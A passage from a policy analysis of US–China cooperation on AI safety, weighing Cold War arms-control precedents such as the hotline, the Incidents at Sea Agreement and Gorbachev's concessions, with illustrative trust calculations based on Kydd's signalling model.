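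There is another explanation for the Soviet change of mind. In 1969 the US Senate narrowly let an American missile defence system go ahead, and Moscow had reason to fear that it would be better than its own. The Soviet government might have wanted a limit on such systems even if none of its scientists had ever met an American. Contact between scientists could explain why Soviet officials understood the case for a treaty, while the American programme explains why they wanted one by then. The episode supports the stepping-stone claim, but it does not show that the meetings would have been enough by themselves.

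Evangelista also found that scientists' influence depended on how each government worked. They had few ways into the closed Soviet system, but if they persuaded the leader, policy could change fast. American scientists could reach officials and legislators more easily but had more trouble turning that access into policy. If China resembles the Soviet Union in this respect, a dialogue with hundreds of Chinese researchers might achieve less than one with a few people who brief Xi.

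Earlier contact also seems to matter when governments want to share safety technology. In the 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic idea of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that a history of engagement between experts was important to that success. The lack of such a history hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances otherwise tended to favour it.

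Three countries are too few to separate the effect of earlier contact from that of their other differences. American officials also worried that better control over its weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them closer to launch. And Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The episode does show one kind of safety cooperation making another possible, but it did not require either superpower to build fewer weapons.

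### The plans for AI

Kimmel's plan for a working group that "ratchets up" rests partly on a survey. He asked two panels to rate twelve possible topics for an official US–China dialogue, scoring from 1 to 5 how feasible progress on each topic was and how valuable it would be. One panel had seven former US officials who had taken part in such dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other had six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety.

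Both panels broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The people from unofficial talks were more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk.

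The survey usefully records what experienced people think, but the panels are tiny. If one former official had changed a rating by two points, the panel's average would have moved by almost 0.3. Kimmel recruited the participants through his professional contacts and their referrals, and the panel of officials included nobody who had negotiated for China. The disagreement between the two panels is also hard to interpret, because the officials may have learned from failure or may be overgeneralizing from talks on other subjects.

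The evidence for the stepping-stone claim has a more basic gap. Kimmel asked whether talks on a topic could make progress on that topic, not whether progress on biosecurity, for example, would make a limit on model development more likely. His ratings can help officials choose a first subject, but they offer no evidence that cooperation on it would lead to political restraint.

The Center for American Progress proposed a more direct route before the September 2026 talks. It wanted the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" from advanced AI that would require them to slow development, starting with a narrow definition and widening it over time. The think tank took the phrase from the post in which Chinese state television asked Washington to distinguish such threats from mere technological competition. It also proposed an emergency line, a working group on slowing development,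 a joint commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control, and a statement by the two presidents.

This plan assumes that both governments would suffer if people lost control of advanced models, and that the Communist Party in particular would fear the chaos, so it does not depend on trust. It also puts restraint on the agenda from the beginning rather than leaving it to emerge by chance. Its weak point is that the definition has to be widened later. A government that expects this will bargain hard over the first version, and whichever country is ahead when the time comes to expand it will have the most to lose. In September, the two sides did not even define what counts as an incident.

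In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose starting with regular exchanges between technical experts on methods for assessing and reducing risks, without bargaining. Red lines and restrictions on releasing models might come later, after the two sides have gradually built confidence. They also say that neither side should adopt a safeguard or slow its development only because the other agrees to do the same.

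That rule would keep the exchange from becoming a dispute over concessions, but it would also remove the usual way rivals agree to limits, because a country that fears falling behind will often hold back only if its rival does. MacCarthy and Schonander's answer is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which they think each government announced a policy it favoured anyway. Similar statements are possible wherever both sides already want the same limit. Agreement is harder when each side wants the limit only for the other, or only if both accept it.

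The first topic rivals choose affects what their cooperation can lead to and how risky it is. Bucknall and 21 co-authors considered four ways joint safety research could harm a participant. It could advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They judged that verification research and drafting common protocols would be less difficult than shared infrastructure or joint testing.

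This ranking is hard to reconcile with Kimmel's. His panels favoured talks about biological and other weapons, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that testing models for such dangers can involve sensitive national security information. RAND adds that a test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks could also help someone train a model to carry them out. Officials could reduce these risks by discussing general testing procedures while keeping the tests themselves secret. Bessent may have meant this when he spoke of exchanging best practices.

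Verification, the use of technical methods to confirm claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it, has a special advantage as a starting point. Without such methods, a government that accepts a limit cannot know whether its rival is cheating. Working on them together commits neither side to a limit, but it removes one of the best reasons for refusing one. In the late Cold War, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways of measuring nuclear explosions, and Bucknall and colleagues credit this with helping arms control to progress. But the two governments were already negotiating limits, so the experiment helped a political effort that had begun without it.

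Western and Chinese academics identified verification as a possible area for cooperation at a Track II dialogue in Venice, but none of the undertakings the two governments have announced since 2024 includes work on it. Cai Cuihong suggested exchanging evaluation methods six months before Bessent said he expected such an exchange, but Bessent could also have got the idea from American laboratories or his own staff.

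These ideas also come from an overlapping group of people. Kimmel took some of his twelve topics from an earlier paper by Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, and Siddiqui co-led the study with Bucknall. A small network can spread a good idea quickly, but agreement within it counts for less than agreement among people who worked independently. Doubts that most of the topics would produce progress came from the former officials on Kimmel's panel, who had experience negotiating with Beijing.

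## When joining safety talks tells a rival something about intentions

Safety talks can matter even if they don't change what either government wants. Two governments may each prefer mutual restraint to victory and still race, because neither knows what the other prefers. If joining talks were good evidence that a government prefers mutual restraint, the talks alone could move both governments toward restraint.

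### Trust as a probability

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory on this idea in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He defines trust as one state's estimate of the probability that the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Applied to AI, trust is a state's estimate of the probability that its rival prefers mutual restraint to winning. A trustworthy state is one with that preference.

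Suppose a trustworthy state values mutual restraint at 4, racing against a restrained rival at 3, racing together at 2 and holding back alone at 0. The threshold formula, (B − S) / [(R − A) + (B − S)], then gives

(2 − 0) / [(4 − 3) + (2 − 0)] = 2/3.

If trustworthy rivals always hold back and others never do, restraint is worthwhile only when a side thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to be trustworthy. The numbers here and in the examples that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values.

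Trust above two thirds may still not be enough, because a trustworthy rival may race out of fear. Suppose Washington thought there was an 80 per cent chance that Beijing was trustworthy and, if so, an 80 per cent chance that it would dare to hold back. The probability of Chinese restraint would be 64 per cent, just below the threshold. Each government therefore has to trust the other and believe that the other trusts it.

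### Cheap and costly signals

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished signals, such as promises, which an honest state and a liar can send equally easily, from indices, behaviour that observers believe is tied to a state's real intentions or abilities. Later scholars used the term *costly signals* for acts that a state intent on racing would not imitate because it would lose too much by doing so.

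Joining safety talks is cheap. It takes up a few officials' time, and a government that intends to race has its own reasons to attend, such as learning about the other side's models. Suppose trustworthy states join talks 95 per cent of the time and untrustworthy ones 90 per cent. An observer who starts with trust of 0.5 should update it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

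(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

Letting foreign inspectors count the chips in a large data centre might be something that 60 per cent of trustworthy states would do but only 10 per cent of untrustworthy ones. If so, the same calculation raises trust to about 0.86, well above two thirds.

| What the rival does | Trustworthy states that would do it | Untrustworthy states that would do it | Trust if it does | Trust if it does not |
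|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins safety talks | 95% | 90% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Performs the costly act | 60% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.31 |

With these numbers, refusing to talk is much stronger evidence about a government's intentions than agreeing to talk. That gives an untrustworthy government one more reason to attend, which makes attendance even weaker evidence.

Repeating the talks raises trust only slowly. Raising it from 0.5 to two thirds would take 13 rounds, even if each round were independent evidence. The rounds would not be independent, because a racing government that found the first meeting worth attending will probably find the next 12 worth attending too.

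### How large the first step should be

A costly signal must also be one that a trustworthy state would risk sending. The central condition in Kydd (2000) is that trustworthy states must be willing to run greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. In the paper's two-round model, each state chooses whether to hold back, sees what the other did, and chooses again.

Suppose the untrustworthy state values winning alone at 4 and mutual restraint at 3, with the other two payoffs the same as above. Let *t* be the trust each side starts with and *a* the importance of the first round compared with the second.

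An untrustworthy state that pretends to be trustworthy gives up 1 in the first round if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races, so its expected loss is *a*(2 − *t*). In return it gets a chance *t* of exploiting a trustworthy rival in the second round, which is worth 2 more than racing together. Pretending is a bad bargain if

*a* > 2*t* / (2 − *t*).

A trustworthy state gains 1 by holding back in the first round if its rival does too, and loses 2 if its rival races. It also gets a chance *t* of mutual restraint in the second round, again worth an extra 2. When trust is below two thirds, it will take the risk if

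*a* < 2*t* / (2 − 3*t*).

With trust of 0.5, the first step should therefore be between two thirds and two times as important as the second. With trust of 0.25, it should be about 0.29 to 0.40 times as important. Some range always exists, and Kydd concluded that two trustworthy states can find a way to reassure each other however suspicious they are at first. But with trust of 0.1, the range is only 0.11 to 0.12, which is too narrow for any real government to hit.

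In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at Purdue University in Indiana. A computer paired them at random and gave each the payoffs of a trustworthy or an untrustworthy state. Players knew their own type and whether the chance that their partner was trustworthy was one in three, one in two or two in three. They played both rounds for small sums of money, and the first round ranged from a fifth as important as the second to twice as important.

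The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves when the first round mattered least and nearly 85 per cent when it mattered most, although they cooperated less often in the latter case. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most in the second round when the first had been moderately important.

Even then they cooperated only a little over 40 per cent of the time, far less than the model predicted. The highest rate, 54 per cent, came with the highest starting trust. Low starting trust made cooperation even rarer, contrary to Kydd's claim. Many of those who refused to cooperate had drawn overly pessimistic conclusions from a partner's cooperative move, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

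The experiment's subjects were students playing for a dollar, so their behavior is weak evidence of how presidents would act. Experienced officials might read signals better, but they would also have more to lose by misreading them, and they may not know the payoffs, as everyone in the laboratory did. The experiment is still a reason to expect a costly signal to change fewer minds than Bayes' rule implies.

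### Osgood's plan and Larson's missed chances

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals to start cooperating despite deep mistrust. He called it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. One state announces a small concession in advance, carries it out on schedule whatever the rival does, and invites the rival to make a concession of its own choosing. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession is larger. The state always keeps enough weapons to survive if the rival cheats.

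The announcement and the schedule are meant to make the concession hard to mistake for an accident or a trick. Based on the model, a single small step may still give up too little to prove much, so the plan relies on the steps getting larger.

President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed within two months. But the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November, so it gave up little by pausing, and both governments already had a reason to want a treaty after the missile crisis.

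In *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, the political scientist Deborah Larson (1997) looks at cases where no agreement followed. She defines a missed opportunity as a situation in which both parties would have preferred at least one available alternative to having no agreement. The test is hard to meet because a historian has to show what each government would have accepted, and offers that a government never expected to honour do not count.

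Austria illustrates the difficulty. In April 1953, President Eisenhower said that signing an Austrian treaty was one way the Soviet Union could show sincerity. Two years later, Moscow signed and withdrew its troops. This was a sacrifice that Washington had asked for, and it helped bring about a summit in Geneva in July 1955, but the two sides agreed to no arms limits there. Mistrust may have made them miss a chance for a deal, or each government may have wanted its weapons more than any deal the other would have signed.

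### Gorbachev's concessions

The most convincing Cold War signals that required a real sacrifice from the sender came from Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985. His first large proposal, in January 1986, was to abolish all nuclear weapons in three stages, but making the offer required little sacrifice. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* cites Gorbachev's spokesman Andrei Grachev as saying that the officers who drafted the plan put the chance of American acceptance close to zero and hoped to score propaganda points. Gorbachev seems to have meant it. President Reagan took the offer seriously, but neither he nor anyone else could tell from the offer alone whether it was sincere or propaganda.

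By contrast, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. To get the treaty, Gorbachev dropped his demand that it be tied to limits on Reagan's planned missile defences.

Gorbachev also gave up the Oka, a new missile that the Soviet military had tested only to 400 kilometres and considered exempt. He and his foreign minister kept the chief of the general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, out of the meeting where they made the concession. The defence minister called the decision a "state crime", and Gorbachev replaced him in May 1987. A leader who wanted a pause before competing again had little reason to enter such a conflict with his own army.

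In late March 1987, shortly before Gorbachev gave up the Oka, Soviet negotiators offered inspections more intrusive than the Americans were ready to accept. Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) argue in *Trust or verification?* that agreeing to inspection is itself an act of trust, because it leaves a state vulnerable to what the inspectors might learn. If so, verification can be evidence of a state's intentions as well as a substitute for such evidence.

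The treaty was less lopsided than the count of missiles suggests. It removed American Pershing II missiles, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Gorbachev called them "a gun pressed to our temple". A modified Oka could also fly up to 600 kilometres, which put it within the treaty's range after all. Savranskaya and Blanton found that Soviet officials proposed in October 1987 not to tell the Americans about this, which suggests that a government can make a real concession and still plan to deceive its rival about the details.

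A year after signing, Gorbachev went further without a treaty. In his *Speech to the United Nations, 1988*, he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. When reporters asked what he wanted in return, he gave the kind of answer Osgood recommended, saying he hoped the Americans and Europeans would "also take certain steps" (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev to Cut Troops*, 1988).

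Not everyone was reassured. *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, pointed out that the Soviet Union would still have more than twice as many people under arms as the United States, and asked whether the cuts would fall on combat troops or construction battalions. Some officials in President George H. W. Bush's new administration suspected the cuts were a scheme to divide NATO, according to the introduction to the Center for History and New Media's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, thinks Bush's caution wasted at least a year in which deep arms cuts were possible, which would be a missed opportunity in Larson's sense.

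The main objection to reading these acts as reassurance is that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the arms race. Good evidence supports this. In January 1986 Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that reviving the country meant freeing it from the burden of the arms race. The Heritage Foundation said that a shrinking pool of recruits was making an army of five million hard to sustain.

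A concession reveals less about a state's intentions when the state is weak, because weakness makes concessions easier for an untrustworthy state. Suppose the share of untrustworthy states willing to make the concession rises from 10 to 40 per cent when they are short of money. If 60 per cent of trustworthy states are still willing, the concession raises trust from 0.5 to only 0.6, below the threshold. For the same reason, if China cancelled a large training run while it was short of advanced chips, Washington would learn little about what China would do once it had enough.

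But poverty does less to explain which cuts Gorbachev made than why he made cuts at all. He could have saved money by scrapping old equipment. Instead he gave up a newly deployed missile that was expensive to destroy, and he let American inspectors in. The economy had also been slowing under his predecessors, who made no comparable offers. Economic trouble probably made him want to end the arms race, and the concessions he chose helped persuade Western leaders that he wanted this. Those leaders had other evidence too, because by 1987 he had freed the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile and loosened censorship.

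Nothing the American and Chinese governments have agreed on AI since 2024 has required a comparable sacrifice from either. Neither has cancelled a system it wanted or let in the other's inspectors.

### Sheehan's case for talking without trust

Sheehan considers trust between superpowers unrealistic, but he thinks the two governments don't need it. In his "AI safety in parallel", the most important decisions happen inside each country. Talks are meant to make both countries better at safety and show each what the other is doing.

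Sheehan thinks they should build confidence in the other side's understanding of the technology, the risks and the ways to reduce them. If Chinese officials say they take a danger "very seriously" and are testing for it, the Americans cannot simply believe them. But he argues that it often becomes obvious during a conversation whether the other side has done serious work. He treats the rival's understanding as one piece of data to combine with an analysis of its interests when predicting what it will do, and doesn't claim that understanding guarantees action.

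He would limit the exchange to techniques that add far more to safety than to capability, such as one that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. If even that seems too risky, the two sides could discuss general approaches to testing. He opposes bargaining over chips because he thinks a government that adopts safeguards as a favour to another will adopt them half-heartedly. If chips are all that Chinese officials want to discuss, he thinks the Americans should leave. He accepts that the whole approach may not be enough.

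Competent answers in safety talks can show that a rival has tested its models for dangerous abilities, because someone who has never done so will struggle to explain which tests gave misleading results or how testers brought out a model's abilities. Test results are even harder to invent when the other side has similar ones. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Shanghai AI Lab developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's. This similarity is better evidence of Chinese understanding than any official's assurance.

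Poor answers are harder to interpret. Diplomats led China's team in Geneva in 2024. If they could not discuss testing in detail, that reflected Beijing's choice of delegates, and perhaps what it wanted from the meeting, but gave very little evidence of what Chinese researchers knew.

An expert can give excellent answers and describe a sound evaluation without knowing whether a bad result would stop a release, or while knowing that it would not. One laboratory's evaluations also reveal little about other companies or about military projects that its staff have never seen. The same limits apply to American experts, whose companies have kept building larger models even though these experts know the dangers.

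Sheehan's approach is strongest where a safeguard is worth having even if the rival does nothing. If a state does better by being careful whether its rival races or is careful, then no threshold applies and trust is irrelevant. Checking whether a model would help terrorists make a pathogen may well be such a safeguard, because the terrorists could attack the country that built the model. Better testing methods from abroad would then make the world safer even if both governments wanted to win the race.

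Delaying a powerful model by six months is different, because the rival can use the time. Sheehan then has to rely on analyzing China's interests, and people who study them disagree about whether China would rather win or have both sides hold back. Competent answers help with that question only if understanding the danger changes what a government wants.

Good answers in safety talks might be evidence that a rival prefers restraint, if understanding the danger makes governments more likely to prefer it. Suppose 70 per cent of governments that understand the danger prefer mutual restraint, compared with 30 per cent of those that do not. If good answers raise the chance that a rival understands from 0.5 to 0.9, then trust, the probability that the rival prefers restraint, rises from 0.5 to 0.66, almost to the threshold. If understanding makes no difference to preferences, trust stays at 0.5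 however good the answers are. A government that fully understood how powerful the next model would be might fear an accident more, or it might want the model more.

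## Confidence-building measures in the years of détente

A government may be able to find out what its rival is doing even if it cannot tell what its rival wants. Suppose 30,000 Soviet soldiers in East Germany leave their barracks and drive west. For the first few days, an exercise would look much the same as preparations for an attack. Other governments can relax a little if Moscow told them three weeks earlier where and when the soldiers would train, but they have reason to worry if it told nobody.

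A *confidence-building measure* is an exchange of information or a rule of conduct that makes a rival's actions easier to interpret without limiting its forces. For example, Moscow could train as many soldiers as it liked, provided it gave notice. Notice prevents mistakes better than it prevents deceit, because a state can announce an exercise and then use it to launch an attack. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, used exercises to prepare for its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia.

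### The hotline and the accidents agreement

The United States proposed a hotline between Washington and Moscow on 12 December 1962, two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, according to Miller (2020), who describes the hotline as the first exception to a stalemate in arms control. The hotline was a teletype rather than a telephone, and operators tested it every day.

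The United States first used the Washington-Moscow hotline when President Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to explain why American warships were moving in the Mediterranean, since Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the ships were joining the war. But Premier Kosygin also used it that week to threaten military action unless Israel halted its advance in Syria, and Johnson answered by sending his fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The hotline helped both leaders make their positions clear but didn't prevent either from escalating.

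President Nixon used the hotline during the India–Pakistan war of 1971, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974, as Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* recounts. President Carter used it once, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, a claim Carter publicly called false.

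In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. The main danger was that one side would mistake an accident or a test for the start of an attack. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and about unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems if they could create a risk of nuclear war. Each would also give advance notice of missile tests that flew beyond its own territory towards the other, and improve its own safeguards as it saw fit.

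According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), fear of accidents also made officials doubt that the hotline would survive a crisis, so they agreed to add satellite links. This was modest spillover from one safety task to another. But the accidents agreement is poor evidence that safety cooperation leads to limits, because it came out of negotiations that were already about limits, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which had begun in 1969.

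The hotline gained new functions over the following decades. It eventually led to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987, which the two governments extended to cyber crises in 2013, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). None of these additions limited a weapon. This history supports R Street's argument that the hotline was valuable for keeping adversaries in contact during crises, not for producing arms control treaties.

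### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Such encounters had become more common because the Soviet fleet was growing and the Vietnam War had brought the two navies closer together, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, which cites the historian David Winkler. Washington proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs then wrote an agreement in only two nine-day sessions. In *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Smith attributes this speed to their keeping the discussion practical and away from political publicity.

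The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 set rules for how captains should behave around the other side's ships. They had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision and keep out of the way of the other fleet's formations. According to *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016), they also had to avoid manoeuvring in busy shipping lanes, and ships watching the other fleet had to keep their distance. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. A 1973 protocol extended this ban to non-military ships.

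The two navies would normally give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. They reported incidents through naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals, and met every year to review them. The agreement did not limit how many ships either navy could build or where on the high seas they could sail.

The annual IncSea reviews survived the collapse of détente. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the USS *Harlan County* was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States complained of six Soviet violations in eight days, and two more incidents followed before the end of the month. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the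 place to seek redress, and that the Soviets might treat a delay as a breach. The Americans went to Moscow in May, where their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The delegation declined the more lavish entertainment outside the capital.

Counting incidents before and after 1972 is a poor way to test the agreement's reputation for making dangerous incidents rarer. American involvement in Vietnam ended soon afterwards, which removed one cause of close encounters. The agreement also gave officers a reason to report behaviour they might once have ignored, so eight complaints in a month could mean that Soviet crews had become more aggressive or that American crews were keeping better records.

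The more convincing evidence concerns particular practices. In 1983, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". He added that after Soviet complaints, the US Navy had changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was unlikely to flatter Moscow, so his account deserves some weight. The agreement did not settle political disputes, though. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the Americans' right to pass through Soviet territorial waters.

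American and Russian officers were still holding the reviews in 2016 and 2017, according to EU Reporter (2017). The model also spread, and the European Leadership Network counted 12 such agreements in force between NATO members and Russia. Yet the agreements did not lead to limits on the American or Soviet navy. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who signed the 1972 agreement for Moscow, directed the expansion of the Soviet fleet, and Lehman campaigned for a 600-ship American fleet. Schmitter called this kind of contained success encapsulation. The case also gives little support to the claim that cooperation provides cover for racing, because Lehman justified his ships by pointing to Soviet naval power, not to the agreement.

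### From Helsinki to the 1990 treaty

On land, confidence-building measures came before a limit on forces. In August 1975, 35 countries signed the Helsinki Final Act, a political agreement that also covered trade and human rights. They promised to give 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The Soviet Union had to give notice only of manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European borders, and each state could decide whether to invite observers.

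The Stockholm Document of September 1986 made the rules much stricter. States had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise in Europe, as far east as the Ural Mountains, that involved at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. They had to invite observers from every participating state to exercises of more than 17,000 troops, and no state could refuse an inspection on its territory. Each country had to accept up to three inspections a year, each by a different state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*.

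Under the Stockholm agreement, a state could hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops only if it had announced it a year ahead, or two years ahead for more than 75,000. This restrained how states used their armies but did not reduce them. Exercises that began without warning to the troops involved were an exception, and a state had to announce them only when they started. Critics in the Warsaw Pact also complained that West Germany had cut some exercises to between 10,000 and 12,000 troops to stay below the threshold.

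In November 1990, 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited the weapons themselves.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Conventional forces treaty, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises to announce | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Left to a separate document on confidence-building |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days; one or two years for the largest | As above |
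| Observers | Voluntary | Compulsory above 17,000 troops | As above |
| Inspection | None | No right of refusal | Compulsory inspection of declared sites and of weapons destruction |
| Limit on forces | None | None | For each alliance, 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters |

The 1990 limits required real cuts, especially from the Soviet Union, which had far more tanks to give up. But before signing, it moved thousands of them east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply.

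### Preparation or a change of leader

It is hard to argue that trust grew in the years between Helsinki and Stockholm. In 1976, the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a new missile aimed at Western Europe and Asia. The Helsinki rules covered only troop manoeuvres, so Moscow did not have to give notice of the missiles. NATO responded in December 1979 by deciding to deploy new American missiles, and Soviet troops entered Afghanistan the same month. In 1981, the Soviet Union gave notice of Zapad-81, a huge exercise near Poland, but did not state its size, an omission Washington called a violation.

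In November 1983, a NATO exercise called Able Archer rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials may have feared that it concealed a real attack, although historians disagree about how seriously Moscow took the danger. The Helsinki threshold, which was designed to prevent misunderstandings about armies, did not apply because Able Archer practised command and communications rather than moving large numbers of troops.

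The continuity of the talks is the best evidence that the early measures prepared the way for the later ones. The Helsinki signatories had agreed to meet again, and at their second follow-up meeting, in Madrid from 1980 to 1983, they authorised the Stockholm conference. It opened in January 1984, two months after Soviet negotiators had walked out of talks on missiles in Europe. Within a week, NATO proposed annual forecasts, compulsory observers, inspections and 45 days' notice, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986). When Moscow became willing to make a deal, diplomats could work from these proposals, and the final agreement contained all of them, with the notice cut to 42 days.

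But Moscow became willing to compromise only after Gorbachev took power. Negotiators at Stockholm had spent most of the first eighteen months arguing over whether to adopt broad declarations or concrete measures. In January 1986, Gorbachev dropped the demand that naval activity be included, and the Soviets later accepted annual calendars of exercises. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Marshal Akhromeyev then came to Stockholm to accept aerial inspection. The Soviets had not made these concessions under Brezhnev or his two successors, despite ten years of Helsinki notices.

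From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Warsaw Pact held talks in Vienna on cutting their forces in central Europe. The Helsinki measures were in force for most of that time, yet the talks ended without a treaty. New talks on conventional forces began in March 1989, three months after Gorbachev announced his unilateral cuts, and produced the 1990 treaty in about twenty months. By then, communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, and Hungary and Czechoslovakia had arranged for Soviet troops to leave, so the treaty partly recorded a withdrawal that was already happening.

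Preparation and political change can have separate effects. The chance of reaching a limit is the chance of a political opening multiplied by the chance that negotiators reach agreement once it comes:

P(limit) = P(opening) × P(agreement | opening).

The European record best supports the version of the stepping-stone claim in which earlier safety cooperation helps rivals use a political opening to agree on limits. Suppose the chance of an opening in a given decade is 20 per cent. If earlier safety work raises the chance of using it from 50 to 80 per cent, the overall chance of a limit rises from 10 to 16 per cent. There is much less evidence that notices of military manoeuvres helped bring about the opening. Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race mainly for other reasons.

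### Ships, manoeuvres and AI

War on the Rocks uses the Cold War record to assess the planned US–China channel for AI incidents as a confidence-building measure. A paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) also cites Cold War hotlines and confidence-building measures in its case for small practical steps on AI.

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes something close to the naval model. It starts from the 1998 maritime agreement between the United States and China, under which military officers still meet. In a standing dialogue, the two countries would define AI incidents, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. This copies the naval model's annual reviews more than its rules at sea. American and Soviet officers could compare a captain's behaviour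 with a written rule at their annual meetings, but reviewers of an AI incident could not do the same until the two countries had agreed on rules for AI.

The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously, and wants a military hotline for AI incidents. *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Knight and Singer (2026), instead uses the sharing of nuclear safety technology as its precedent. Knight and Singer want the two countries to compare how they run safety tests while keeping specific tactics secret. That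 could make models safer, but it would not help either government interpret an incident already under way.

The naval rules would need little change to cover some military AI. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, asks what should happen when one country's autonomous drone ship collides with the other's. The two navies could require drone ships to keep clear of other vessels and could review collisions every year. The article also asks what should happen when an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, which is a harder case.

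In cyberspace, the closest equivalent of a ship is an AI agent operating on another country's networks. "Stay well clear" could become a rule that agents keep out of hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems. But a Soviet destroyer was visible and flew a flag. Investigators may need days to find out who launched an agent and whether it was following orders. A private company may also own the agent, so a government could not correct its behaviour as easily as Lehman changed procedures for his pilots. A useful report might also reveal a weakness the other side could exploit. Triolo told VOA that whether an incident channel lasts will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

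| Cold War measure | Possible equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
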